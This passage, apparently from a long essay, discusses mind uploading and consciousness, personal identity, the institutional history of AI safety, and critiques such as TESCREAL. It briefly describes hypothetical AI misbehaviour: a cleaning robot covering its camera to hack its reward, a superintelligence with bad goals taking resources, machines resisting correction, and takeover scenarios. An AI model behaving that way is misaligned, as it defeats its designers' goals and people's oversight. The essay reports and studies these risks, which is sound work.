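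Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI and centuries overall, so his argument can hold even if progress slows a great deal. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not hinder research much when it goes only a little beyond present knowledge. He gives good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion within weeks or months, but weaker reasons to think that machines will stay near the human level.

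### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers defined intelligence by what a system does, so none of this depends on whether machines have experiences. He needed that definition because the American philosopher John Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, even though he didn't understand a word. When critics suggested a program that copied the brain neuron by neuron, Searle imagined doing the same job by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and said there would be no understanding there either. He argued that simulating something does not duplicate it, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

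Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, a revised extract from the 2010 article, agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't a real one, but argues that a simulated computer is a real computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of, and others only on how its parts affect one another. If consciousness is one of the latter, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious. Chalmers adds that nobody has any idea how silicon could produce experience, or how neurons do.

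To show which kind of property consciousness is, he used a version of Moravec's operation in which tiny devices replace a patient's neurons one at a time. The patient's behaviour never changes, but there are three possibilities for their consciousness.

- **It vanishes suddenly.** Some single replacement would then have to switch it off. If the part was a large one, the surgeon could replace it in smaller pieces, until the whole of someone's experience depended on one neuron or less. Chalmers thought this extremely unlikely.
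- **It fades.** Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white, or hear but not see, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. This would be a conscious person hopelessly wrong about their own experience.
- **It stays.** Chalmers considered this by far the most plausible, and concluded that a full upload would be conscious too.

Searle had already described the fading case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), and he didn't find it absurd. His patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he can see a red object. Chalmers thinks this is strange enough to count against the theory that allows it, while Searle uses it to illustrate how far behaviour can diverge from experience. Like the button in Moravec's operation, the thought experiment can't establish which of them is right.

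Chalmers also expected most people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives had partly uploaded and seemed fine. He is probably right, but their friends and relatives would seem equally fine if Searle were correct.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist, replied to Chalmers in the same 2014 book. He regards consciousness as a biological process like photosynthesis, and a computer can simulate every step of photosynthesis without making any sugar. A functionalist would answer that sugar is a substance that someone can weigh, whereas nobody has identified a substance that a brain makes and that *is* its experience. A pocket calculator does real addition, although nothing in it resembles a brain. Pigliucci could still be right, but he needs a reason to think that a simulation would leave out consciousness as it leaves out sugar.

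Embodied views emphasize the body beyond the brain. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from the McGovern Institute, presents the opinions of six brain researchers at MIT. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist, says "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts" and compares uploading to the old belief in an immortal soul. Her colleague Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Chalmers can accommodate part of the embodied view, since his upload has artificial eyes, ears and limbs, and copies whatever else in the brain matters besides neurons. That would satisfy someone who thinks a mind needs some kind of body, but not Lienkaemper, who accepts that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious but objects that it would lack things she values, such as her connection to the natural world.

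### A scan that leaves the original alive

Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a machine that scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts an emulation of him, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and expect to go home to his house. If BioDave then breaks his leg and DigiDave learns chess, they are no longer alike.

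| Theory of what makes someone the same person | BioDave | DigiDave | If the scan had destroyed the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: the same living brain or body | Is Dave | Is a new person | Dave died |
| Psychological: continuous memories and character, whatever carries them | Is continuous with Dave | Is equally continuous with Dave | Dave survived as DigiDave |
| Closest continuer: whichever later being is most closely related to the original | Is Dave | Is a new person | Dave survived as DigiDave |
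| Branching: one person can have two continuations | Continues Dave | Also continues Dave | Dave survived as DigiDave |

The biological answer is simple, and it fits how BioDave's family would probably react. But it makes DigiDave's mind irrelevant to whether he is Dave, even if he remembers every day of Dave's life.

A psychological theory has a problem here because BioDave and DigiDave are equally good candidates for being Dave. If both are Dave, then BioDave is DigiDave, which is false, since only one of them has a broken leg. The theorist could say that a person survives only when there is no rival, but then the scan ended Dave's life although he walked out of the clinic unharmed. Requiring the memories to continue in the normal way, through the same brain, avoids this, but it also rules out surviving as an upload.

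On the closest-continuer theory, DigiDave is Dave if the scanner happens to kill the patient, but not if the patient survives. His identity therefore depends on events elsewhere, since DigiDave himself is the same in both cases. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

Branching theories drop the assumption that exactly one successor must continue the original person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that when a person branches, the original is not strictly identical to either successor but has the relation that matters in survival to both. Michael Cerullo applied a similar idea to uploading in 2015, defending what he called branching identity. The usual objection is that two things can't both be one thing. Defenders can reply that this is a point about the word "identity", which Dave had no reason to care about. David Lewis proposed instead that two people were there from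 the start and shared a single body until the scan.

Even if both continue Dave, it isn't obvious who owns the house or who is married. If technicians offer to kill BioDave painlessly on Friday because DigiDave is doing well, BioDave won't find that very reassuring. A branching theorist can agree with him, since the branches have already separated and killing either would end a distinct life. Moravec had made the same point about duplicates that had spent a year apart.

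Chalmers used the case to argue for pessimism about destructive uploading. When the original is still there, DigiDave seems not to be Dave. Destroying the original does nothing to DigiDave, so it can hardly turn him into Dave. Chalmers also argued for optimism, using gradual replacement. If 1% of Dave's brain is replaced with digital parts every month, he is entirely digital after a hundred months, and it is hard to believe that he died in any one of them. The same replacement could be done over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is not clear why doing it all at once should be different.

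These arguments can't both be sound. The gradual one has the same form as the old puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain never seems to matter, yet eventually there is no heap. A pessimist can also argue that a person survives gradual uploading because of the intermediate stages, as a ship survives having its planks replaced one by one, while a second ship built to the same plan is not the original. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leaned towards optimism about the destructive kind, but said he would hesitate before trying it.

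The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. In *Artificial You* (2019) she argues that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space and time, while an upload involves a jump, because information leaves a brain and appears in a computer that may be far away. It could even appear in several computers at once. She also objects to saying that a mind is a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, and a person is not. Believers in uploading can accept the second point by identifying the person with a particular running process. They can reply to the first that a continuous path matters for tables and chairs, but people who want to survive want their memories, plans and affections to continue. That reply works only for someone who already leans towards a psychological theory of personal identity.

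### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, Chalmers and David Bourget asked philosophers, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" They also asked a related question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. The *Survey Results* give these figures for the two questions.

| | Survival | Death | Other answers | Respondents |
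|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |

The percentages combine people who accepted an answer with people who leaned towards it. All respondents were philosophers who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and 23% of those invited completed the survey. A random sixth of respondents received the uploading question, and the other answers came from people who volunteered for extra questions, so enthusiasts may have had somewhat more weight.

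The gap between the rows suggests that some philosophers would accept a copy made of flesh but not one made of software. But doubts about machine consciousness can't easily explain the whole majority for "death", because in the same survey 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and only 27% rejected it. Some respondents probably thought that an upload would be conscious but would be someone else. Respondents also weren't told whether the replacement was gradual or sudden, a distinction Chalmers considered very important.

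Philosophers' answers vary greatly with their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 version of the survey, 67% of those who held a psychological view thought the teletransporter preserved the person, compared with 12% of those who held a biological one.

Uncertainty about whether uploading is survival could matter to someone deciding whether to upload. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis in favour of uploading, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient dying after a car crash who can choose between a scan and a risky brain transplant. If the scan is sure to work and the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that uploading is survival, the transplant is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 30%.

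### Which safety conclusions depend on the answers

A superintelligence could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious, and whether or not a person can survive being uploaded. A machine with goals that required the planet's resources could take them without feeling anything. Other conclusions do depend on whether machines can be conscious and whether people survive uploading.

| Conclusion | Depends on whether emulations are conscious? | Depends on whether people survive uploading? |
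|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with bad goals could kill everyone | No | No |
| Fast emulations could do AI safety research | No, if they behave like the original researchers | No |
| Overworking or torturing emulations wrongs them | Yes, on most moral views | No |
| People could keep up with AI by uploading themselves | Yes, if they are to experience the result | Yes |
| A future full of digital minds would be extremely valuable | Yes, on most moral views | No |

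A mistake about whether uploads are conscious would be worst if people uploaded themselves to keep up with AI. Chalmers thought that people would probably have to leave their biological brains behind in the long run to match machines. If everyone did so and Searle was right that uploads would not be conscious, nobody would be left to experience anything, though the uploads would still report that all was well. This could happen even if no AI disobeyed anyone.

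Doubts about growth do affect the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. According to Thorstad, someone who gives up the singularity hypothesis but still predicts an existential catastrophe must also explain how one AI could get ahead of all its rivals, how it could do enough damage without almost magical abilities, and why people should work on the problem now instead of leaving it to a richer and better-informed generation. These demands are fair, but he also acknowledges that some recent arguments for the danger do not rely on an explosion, and his reasons for expecting slower growth do not suggest that an AI would have good goals. The argument for waiting also gets weaker as machines approach the human level, whatever happens after that.

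Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argued that personal identity could matter to safety, because software able to copy itself would find no sharp line between itself and others, and this could make it ethical. He wrote that even a goal like making paperclips is too vague to program completely, since someone has to decide whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence would have to work out the details by making its goals and beliefs fit together. It would see its future copies as continuing its own project, and would likewise see itself as continuing the project of its designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' aims are bound up with other people's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which is close to acting ethically.

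Petersen's step back to the designers is the doubtful part of his argument. Children can know exactly what their parents wanted from them and still want something else, and a machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions without adopting them. Petersen admitted that his argument would not apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to program in full. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and advised people to be very careful.

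## How the field moved from transhumanist institutes to AI laboratories, 2010–2024

Nick Bostrom ran an Oxford institute that began by studying human enhancement and became known for its work on AI. During the 2010s, people and ideas from his institute and from the Singularity Summits reached the companies that now build the most capable AI systems.

### Human enhancement gives way to AI at Oxford

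James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. According to a story told at the institute and retold in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found the details hazy after twenty years. If the story is true, transhumanism may have helped win the money. But Martin already thought humanity was living through a "make or break century", so the talk of existential risk alone may have persuaded him.

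Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes how the institute used its funding. Anders Sandberg was one of its first researchers and, like Bostrom, had been an Extropian. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky spoke.

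Around 2010 the institute wound down most of its work on enhancement. The subject still interested academics and the public, but the staff expected AI and catastrophic risks to matter more over the following years. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke and participants received an early manuscript of the book. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

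Two transhumanists brought their interests into a university, then set aside one of the most transhumanist of those interests. Sandberg warns that his history is not impartial, but the dates of the projects and appointments support it.

### Thiel's investment in DeepMind

Hassabis had secured Californian funding through the 2010 Singularity Summit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, his biographer Sebastian Mallaby explains that Hassabis had found almost no venture capital in London when he started an earlier company. At the Summit he met Peter Thiel, also a strong chess player, and talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him home the next day, heard his pitch and invested about $2 million. Mallaby thinks nobody else would have backed an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

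If Mallaby is right, the Summit's most important result was an introduction that helped people who wanted to build advanced AI. That doesn't show that Thiel invested for transhumanist reasons. According to a review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

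Some accounts name Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety, alongside Thiel as a funder of DeepMind. In a correction under the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who appears to be Tallinn wrote that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million.

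### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

*Superintelligence* came out later that year and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Musk became a donor to the institute. Ough reports that Sam Altman, the new head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had come across nothing better on the dangers of AI. The following year, Bostrom spoke to a United Nations committee. Many AI practitioners still doubted that there was any real science to AI safety, and Sandberg writes that the institute's staff began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them.

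Musk had heard the argument before he could have read the book. He met Hassabis through Thiel, who had invested in both Musk's business and DeepMind. By Mallaby's account, Musk said that a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and in 2015 he and Altman set up OpenAI as a rival.

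OpenAI's founders said that a profit-making company such as Google should not control a technology that might destroy humanity. Mallaby believes they meant it, since people at every early AI laboratory talked this way, but he also describes Musk as someone who wanted to win. Two of the founders had publicly praised Bostrom's book shortly before starting OpenAI. This is good evidence that they took his argument seriously, but weaker evidence that the book led them to start OpenAI. It is no evidence that they wanted to become posthuman, because a reader could accept Bostrom's warning and ignore his hopes.

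### Open Philanthropy and the end of the institute

Martin's school, the insurer Amlin and private donors together gave the Future of Humanity Institute a little over £4 million up to 2016. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It listed the 2017 grant under potential risks from advanced AI, though the institute could spend the money on anything. By then the institute no longer depended on a patron who liked to hear about transhumanism, or on Amlin, whose questions, Sandberg admits, were never a natural fit.

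The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford grew to about 40 people. Its largest team worked on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions for developing AI, and left in 2021 to become a separate organisation. Other researchers moved to companies. Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. He later led alignment work at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic.

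Much of the 2018 grant went unspent because in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. Former staff told Ough they thought the faculty wanted to stifle their work. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also blamed the institute, writing that it had suffered heavily for "being uncooperative".

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. He published it himself with an apology. Oxford University suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. It closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. By Bostrom's account, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

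### From the singularity to a cleaning robot

In 2010 people in this circle still talked openly about transforming humanity. The press release for that year's Singularity Summit, published in the Foresight Institute's *Join us at Singularity Summit Aug 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010), asks whether brain implants could boost human intelligence and whether anyone could create an AI smarter than Einstein. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes Michael Vassar, then the Singularity Institute's president, as saying that either robots would kill you and everyone you love or "you are going to live forever".

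*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes five ways a learning machine might cause accidents, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had once defined an AI's goal through a simulated brain.

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
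- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions.** Habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

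The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) had raised some of the same questions about a much more powerful machine.

| Question | *Creating Friendly AI* | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| What if the designers specify the wrong goal? | An AI that must make people smile | A robot that covers its camera |
| How can a machine learn what people want from incomplete guidance? | It treats their words as evidence of what they meant | It learns from limited feedback |
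| Will it accept correction? | A central problem | Not one of the five |
| Will its goals stay the same as it improves itself? | A central problem | Not one of the five |
| How could a superintelligence be benevolent? | The purpose of the whole work | Set aside as needlessly speculative |

The first two questions survived because engineers could study them in existing software. Work on others continued elsewhere, including at the Oxford institute, which worked on systems that would accept correction or interruption. Uploading and human enhancement disappeared from the technical agenda.

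The similarities alone don't prove that Amodei and colleagues got their problems from transhumanists, since any engineer who trains a robot may find that it meets its target without doing the intended task. But the researchers mention the Oxford institute and MIRI among related efforts, and they credit MIRI with studying a few of the same problems more philosophically. They knew the older work and chose to restate part of it in terms that machine-learning researchers would accept.

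The new vocabulary spread. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a young field that forecasts what AI will be able to do and aims for "provably beneficial" systems. The field had no conference of its own, but by then the main machine-learning conferences regularly held workshops on AI safety. The older term "singularity" never fully disappeared, however. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that people will look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

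### How newcomers pick up the ideas

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits people, spreads its ideas, and comes to agree on what it knows. They examined what the community writes and organises, much as an ethnographer would. According to an announcement from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, they analysed four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

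Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums where people discuss it, and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that one community has shaped most of her important decisions and is now shaping what journalists and governments think.

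They found that these activities reinforce one another and hold several overlapping groups together as one community. Because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching public debate. Money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried also helped, paying for many of the community's projects in 2022, and the community carried on after his exchange went bankrupt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights their finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, which could lead everyone to think alike.

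The study by Ahmed and colleagues is good evidence of how a newcomer can absorb a set of beliefs, but it doesn't measure how many researchers hold them. A belief that spreads through friends and forums may also still be true. The study treats effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as the foundational ideas, so a student could follow the whole path it describes without wanting to live forever.

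### What researchers told an interviewer

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked how human-level AI might arrive, how it could go wrong and what mistakes the field had made.

| View | Number who expressed it |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI might take over, roughly as in the usual story | 7 (2 disagreed) |
| A hard takeoff is likely | 4 (1 thought it unlikely) |
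| The field has relied too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| The field is too insular | 8 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |

These numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The interviewer looked for people who were senior, held varied opinions, or were easy to reach. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore can't show what share of the field expected an intelligence explosion, only that some researchers outside MIRI still did. None of the standard questions was about transhumanism.

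Some people who expected a hard takeoff had reasons beyond Good's argument. David Krueger, a professor of AI, found it plausible that the world could go from normal life to superhuman systems "running amok" in less than a month. He thought self-improvement could cause this, but so could international tensions that led governments to drop safeguards, or AI systems quickly acquiring more computers, data or robots.

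Critics of theory mostly objected to Yudkowsky's essays and *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner disputed Bostrom's warning that an AI trained with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, would end up pursuing the reward itself. Turner accepted that some systems might do this but denied that the method makes it inevitable. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work, arguing that MIRI did most of it before researchers had capable general models to experiment on.

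Daniel Filan, another interviewee, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might still have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made governments pay attention.

Larger surveys mostly cover other topics or other groups. One survey of 1,714 AI researchers produced a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, but few of them work on safety. The 2014 LessWrong survey covered longevity and MIRI's mission, but it sampled the website's readers rather than safety researchers specifically.

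### Would people have worried anyway?

AI safety may also have roots outside transhumanism. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, goes back to Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960 that as machines improved, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". Alan Turing had said something similar in 1951. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on AI that would benefit people. Developers can also face safety problems, such as a robot that learns to cover its own camera, whatever they think about the singularity.

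This account plausibly explains where the worry could have come from, but it is less convincing about how the field grew. Wiener and Turing were famous, yet decades passed without a field forming around their warnings. Russell may well have reached his views by himself, but he isn't a fully independent case either, since he was already in contact with Bostrom's circle when he gave the main lecture at a conference the Oxford institute hosted in 2013. Wang, too, traces the culture of AI safety to transhumanism as well as to cybernetics, Wiener's science of control and communication.

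Machine-learning researchers would very probably have discovered reward hacking without transhumanists, but they might not have worked on human extinction so early. Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Transhumanists and their successors supported the subject when universities mostly would not, so they probably had more effect on its timing and its emphasis on extinction than on whether it would exist.

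### The cost of a small world

The field had to support itself for so long that it developed its own ways of working. Transformer describes researchers who share offices, homes and partners, publish first on LessWrong, and depend on a few donors with ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so even some of the criticism comes from within the network.

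Critics say this leads to poor research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study how AI models work internally keep reinventing existing methods because they don't follow mainstream conferences. Other researchers compare studies of AI "scheming" with the ape language experiments of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could talk read too much into the animals' behavior. These researchers want stricter evidence because they think scheming is a serious risk.

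AI safety researchers reply that they don't have time to wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also often bad, and some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, points out that he can assess someone he already knows much more quickly.

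These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't explain why outsiders should be missing from the discussion afterwards. When Krueger asked researchers why they avoided the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Publishing quickly need not rule out outside scrutiny. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publicly share the materials behind their results and document how they tested them, so that outsiders can challenge the community's claims without joining it first.

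## The charge that AI safety rests on a transhumanist ideology, 2008 to the present

Some outsiders argue that AI safety took its picture of the future from transhumanism, and that this is a reason to distrust the field. The charge combines three claims that people often confuse: that the field's ideas come from transhumanism, that its members hold transhumanist beliefs today, and that those beliefs affect what companies and governments do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the others were false.

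### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

An early version of the charge concerned Moravec and Kurzweil, not AI safety. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world and found three features in both.

| Feature | Apocalyptic religion | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Believers feel out of place in the present world | Bodily life frustrates people with its limits |
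| A new world | God will establish a heavenly one | Intelligent machines will take over the cosmos |
| New bodies | The faithful receive purified ones | People copy their minds into machines |

The comparison fits Moravec well, and also the teenage Yudkowsky, who called superintelligences "Powers" and trusted them to find the meaning of life. But the comparison is less exact than it looks in the table. Geraci and Robinson recall that Noreen Herzfeld, who studies religion and computing, found that the promises of posthuman life conflict with most of Christianity's promises.

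*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, by the religion scholar Geraci, attributes the belief in uploading to apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. If he is right, people might hold the belief whether or not the evidence supports it.

Showing that a forecaster is biased weakens the case for a prediction but doesn't show that the prediction is false. Suppose a reader gives uploading a 20% chance of working this century, then raises that to 30% because Moravec, an expert on robots, is so confident. If Geraci shows that Moravec would have been equally confident whatever the evidence, the reader should go back to 20%, but no lower, because the reader has learned nothing new about brains or computers.

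A critic who wanted to show that hope drives a forecast could look for dates that fall conveniently within the forecaster's lifetime. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity might be an example, since he would be 97 that year and hopes to live much longer. LessWrong's readers fit the pattern less well, because in 2014 their median date was 2090, when most of them would be dead without life extension, which many of them doubted.

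A religious parallel could also count against a prediction if similar predictions had usually failed. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, notes that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses, and doubts the leap from a machine that answers emails to a godlike one. But it isn't obvious that forecasts about AI belong with prophecies rather than with engineering forecasts, some of which come true. Deciding where they belong requires examining the engineering, and after that the comparison with religion adds very little.

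Geraci's parallel also fits transhumanist hopes better than it fits the fears of AI safety researchers, because someone who expects a badly designed machine to kill everybody is not promising anyone a purified body.

### The TESCREAL paper

In April 2024 the journal First Monday published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in which Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a much broader charge. They ask why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) when nobody agrees on how to define it. The term usually means a machine that can do most of what people can.

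1. **Descent.** The values behind the project come from Anglo-American eugenics. An early wave of eugenicists tried to improve the population over generations by controlling who had children. A later wave hoped to use genetic engineering and other technology to improve individuals, and modern transhumanism belongs to it. The other ideologies in the acronym grew out of transhumanism or alongside it.
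2. **Membership.** The same people helped to found or lead several of these movements.
3. **Goal.** The movements share a vision of posthumans who spread through space and live in enormous numbers, many of them as digital minds. AGI is supposed to make this possible, or to destroy it if something goes wrong.
4. **Harm.** The prejudices of the eugenicists survive among people building AGI. Their systems hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility.
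5. **Remedy.** Engineers can't properly test a system that is meant to do everything. They should build well-scoped systems, which have a defined task, and test those.

The paper mainly criticizes the race to build AGI. It includes AI safety researchers in that criticism because many of them want a safe AGI, and so accept that somebody should build one. The argument can hold even if some of the people involved are not transhumanists. According to Globaia's guide to the paper, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views.

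### Does a connection with eugenics discredit the field?

The history behind the charge is partly right. Julian Huxley supported eugenics and popularised the word "transhumanism", though Max More says the modern movement came up with the word independently. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers selective breeding as a way to raise intelligence, but sets it aside because it would take many generations and face "major political and moral hurdles". It then turns to faster methods, such as genetic selection.

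Whether that counts as eugenics depends on the definition. The book discusses eugenics with some interest in the broad sense of any attempt to improve human heredity, but rejects it in the narrower sense of governments deciding who may have children, though partly for practical reasons. *noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a defence of longtermism, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but concedes that some longtermist proposals could make inequality worse.

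A blog post called *Against TESCREALISM* objects that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather, for example, does not make someone a eugenicist. The objection is correct as far as it goes. The strength of an argument that a machine might resist correction does not depend on who thought of it.

Gebru and Torres can answer that the prejudices were passed on with the ideas, but then they need evidence about the people who hold the ideas now. Bostrom's racist email of 1996 is evidence about one influential person when he was young, and only weak evidence about a researcher who joined the field in 2020. Biased AI systems are weak evidence too, because a model trained on text from the internet can learn prejudices from that text even if nobody at the company that built it has heard of transhumanism.

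### Shared premises and a shared creed

Bostrom is also the obvious example of overlapping membership, and Gebru and Torres use him as one in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion of their paper. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropians' debates and made some of the best-known arguments for longtermism. Yudkowsky was an Extropian who later founded the rationalist community.

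The list is less convincing in its more marginal entries. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he was apparently great friends with cosmists, although he had never met one. Modern cosmism is the hope that posthumans will spread through the universe and transform it.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share some unusual assumptions. They think human minds aren't unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will greatly affect how it goes, and humanity's descendants should settle other stars. Brennan compares this to American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and "liberal democracy" would be a good name for these shared beliefs, but it would still be a mistake to treat the two as one party.

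Brennan complains that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. According to Brennan, it is fairly common for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and gives no figures. But the claim is plausible, because the argument that a powerful machine might have bad goals doesn't depend on wanting to upload one's mind.

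The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that the investor Marc Andreessen once described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Andreessen believes people who delay AI will be to blame for deaths it could have prevented. Yudkowsky believes AI built with present knowledge would kill everyone, and wants research to stop indefinitely.

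Torres answers this on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Torres says there that the two sides have "more or less identical" visions of the future and disagree about how to get there safely. This fairly describes Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who both hope that intelligent life will spread to the stars. The label therefore helps explain why they talk to each other at all. It doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote on a ban, because it covers both the ban's strongest supporters and its strongest opponents.

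### Would people fear extinction without the utopia?

In the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres argues that the utopia is built into the term "existential risk", because on the standard definition anything that prevented a universe full of happy digital posthumans would count as an existential catastrophe. This is true of Bostrom's original paper, which counts a "crunch" as a disaster even if everyone goes on living contentedly.

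Torres objects on moral grounds that longtermists would regard the death of eight billion people as a smaller tragedy than trillions of future lives never beginning. Torres argues that people who reason this way might sacrifice those now alive for a distant paradise.

Brennan replies that fear of AI doesn't depend on this reasoning. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone in the next thirty years. The expected death toll among the eight billion people now alive is then 400 million, which is enough to make AI a priority without counting anyone unborn. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight, and only the huge number of possible future lives could justify much concern. Brennan says that almost nobody who works on AI risk believes the odds are that small. Most expect very powerful AI well before 2100.

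Brennan concludes from this that the dispute is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", which goes a little too far. A research programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives on average, and a donor who cared only about people now alive might do better to spend the money on malaria nets. A longtermist would fund the research. Values therefore matter more for choosing between projects with small effects than for deciding whether a large risk of extinction is worth worrying about.

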